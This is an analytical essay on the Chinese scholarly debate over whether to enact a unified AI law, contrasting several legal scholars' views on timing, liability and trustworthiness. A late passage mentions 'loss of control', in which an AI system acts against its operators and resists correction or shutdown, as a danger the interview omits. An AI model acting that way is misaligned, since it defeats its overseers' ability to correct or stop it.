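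Two academic drafts had helped create that mood. A research group at CASS, Zhi's academy, published the first version of its Model Law in August 2023, and DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) made it available in English. The group proposed a national AI office, permits for AI on a "negative list" of risky uses, and simple registration for other AI. Zhi would collect experience before choosing a general system, whereas the CASS group drafted one first and revised it in later versions.

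Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law led the other project, the scholars' draft of 2024. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》？* (2024) ("What kind of AI law does China need?"), Zhang argues for a statute of general provisions that aims to promote development, with more detailed institutions to follow in steps. Zhang and Zhi agree on putting development first and on how uncertain the technology is. Zhang, however, thinks general provisions can cope with the uncertainty. Zhang also believes countries compete over AI rules as well as AI technology, so waiting has a drawback that Zhi does not consider.

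Mei Xiaying, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics, agrees with Zhi that the time is not fully ripe for a unified law, but for more theoretical reasons. In *人工智能立法的基本问题* ("Basic questions of AI legislation", 2025), Mei argues that legislators are still changing how they think about the subject, that law responds to technology late and only in part, and that a unified law for a new field needs new and systematic content. Mei holds that this content would have to come from two ideas, deep-learning algorithms and the relationship between humans and machines.

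More court cases and local laws would partly answer Zhi's case for delay, but they would do little to answer Mei's. Mei thinks that transparency, accountability and explainability will not form a coherent theory until researchers can open the "black box" of how these algorithms reach their results. This argument also counts against Zhi's proposal to move the transparency rules into a higher-ranking law. If nobody can yet say coherently what algorithmic transparency requires, that move is premature too.

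The most direct challenge comes from Wang Yi, who is also at Zhi's institute. In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* ("Rebuilding the purpose of AI legislation around trustworthiness", 2026), Wang calls for a dedicated AI law whose stated purpose is to make AI trustworthy. Wang accepts that step-by-step legislation deals with new problems quickly, but argues that it produces overlapping rules, conflicting definitions and inconsistent requirements, which leave companies unable to plan and the public unable to tell what protection it has.

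Wang accepts, much as Zhi does, that nobody can yet tell which of AI's problems need law and which will disappear as the technology improves. Zhi sees this as a reason to wait, but Wang argues that lawmakers should set one stable purpose and a few minimum rules now because waiting will not bring certainty.

Wang keeps the minimum rules abstract so that they can outlast changes in the technology, and Zhi's objection about empty principles applies to them. Wang would let regulators write and update the details, which would leave much of the working law in departmental rules, roughly where it is today, but with common definitions and a common purpose. On liability, Wang borrows from Zhou Hui and would presume fault when something goes wrong in design, then rely mainly on strict liability once a system serves the public, so that a company could have to pay even if it had been careful. Zhi asks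 for clear boundaries of liability but doesn't say how strict it should be.

The institute has no common position on these questions. Wang cites Zhou Hanhua, another scholar there, as arguing that low-ranking "small, quick, nimble" rules should come first, a view close to Zhi's.

### The dangers Zhi names

Most of the dangers Zhi names are harms to individuals: the misuse of personal information, and algorithms that treat people unfairly in hiring and services. Zhi mentions national security and dependence on foreign technology only when discussing international exchange and industrial policy.

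Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it, is not on the list. Zhi also does not mention AI that helps someone build a weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. Zhi comes closest with the word "controllable" in the remark about the Cybersecurity Law and a call for "bottom-line thinking", but does not specify which disasters that thinking should guard against. Zhi wants China to turn the Global AI Governance Initiative into practical measures, but does not single out its provision that developers keep AI under human control. These omissions do not prove that Zhi thinks the danger is small, since Legal Daily's reporter asked about legislative models and priorities, not about very capable systems.

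Others in the debate go a little further. Jiang Yi, the planning commission's spokesperson, said that people must lead AI's development and that China must respond to its effects on the economy and jobs. Mei would base the law on human primacy and safety, and would include rules for alignment, which means making an AI system's behaviour match human intentions. Mei still calls AI "self-awareness" an illusion. Wang concentrates on data leaks, discrimination and unclear responsibility, much as Zhi does, and leaves autonomous agents to future research. But Wang would require developers to assess risks during research, before a product exists.

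That requirement matters for the most capable systems, which can be dangerous while a laboratory is still training them. Neither the Interim Measures nor rules for cars and hospitals cover that stage. One more narrow rule, on the development of very capable models, could close the gap without giving up the field-by-field approach, but Zhi does not propose one in the interview.
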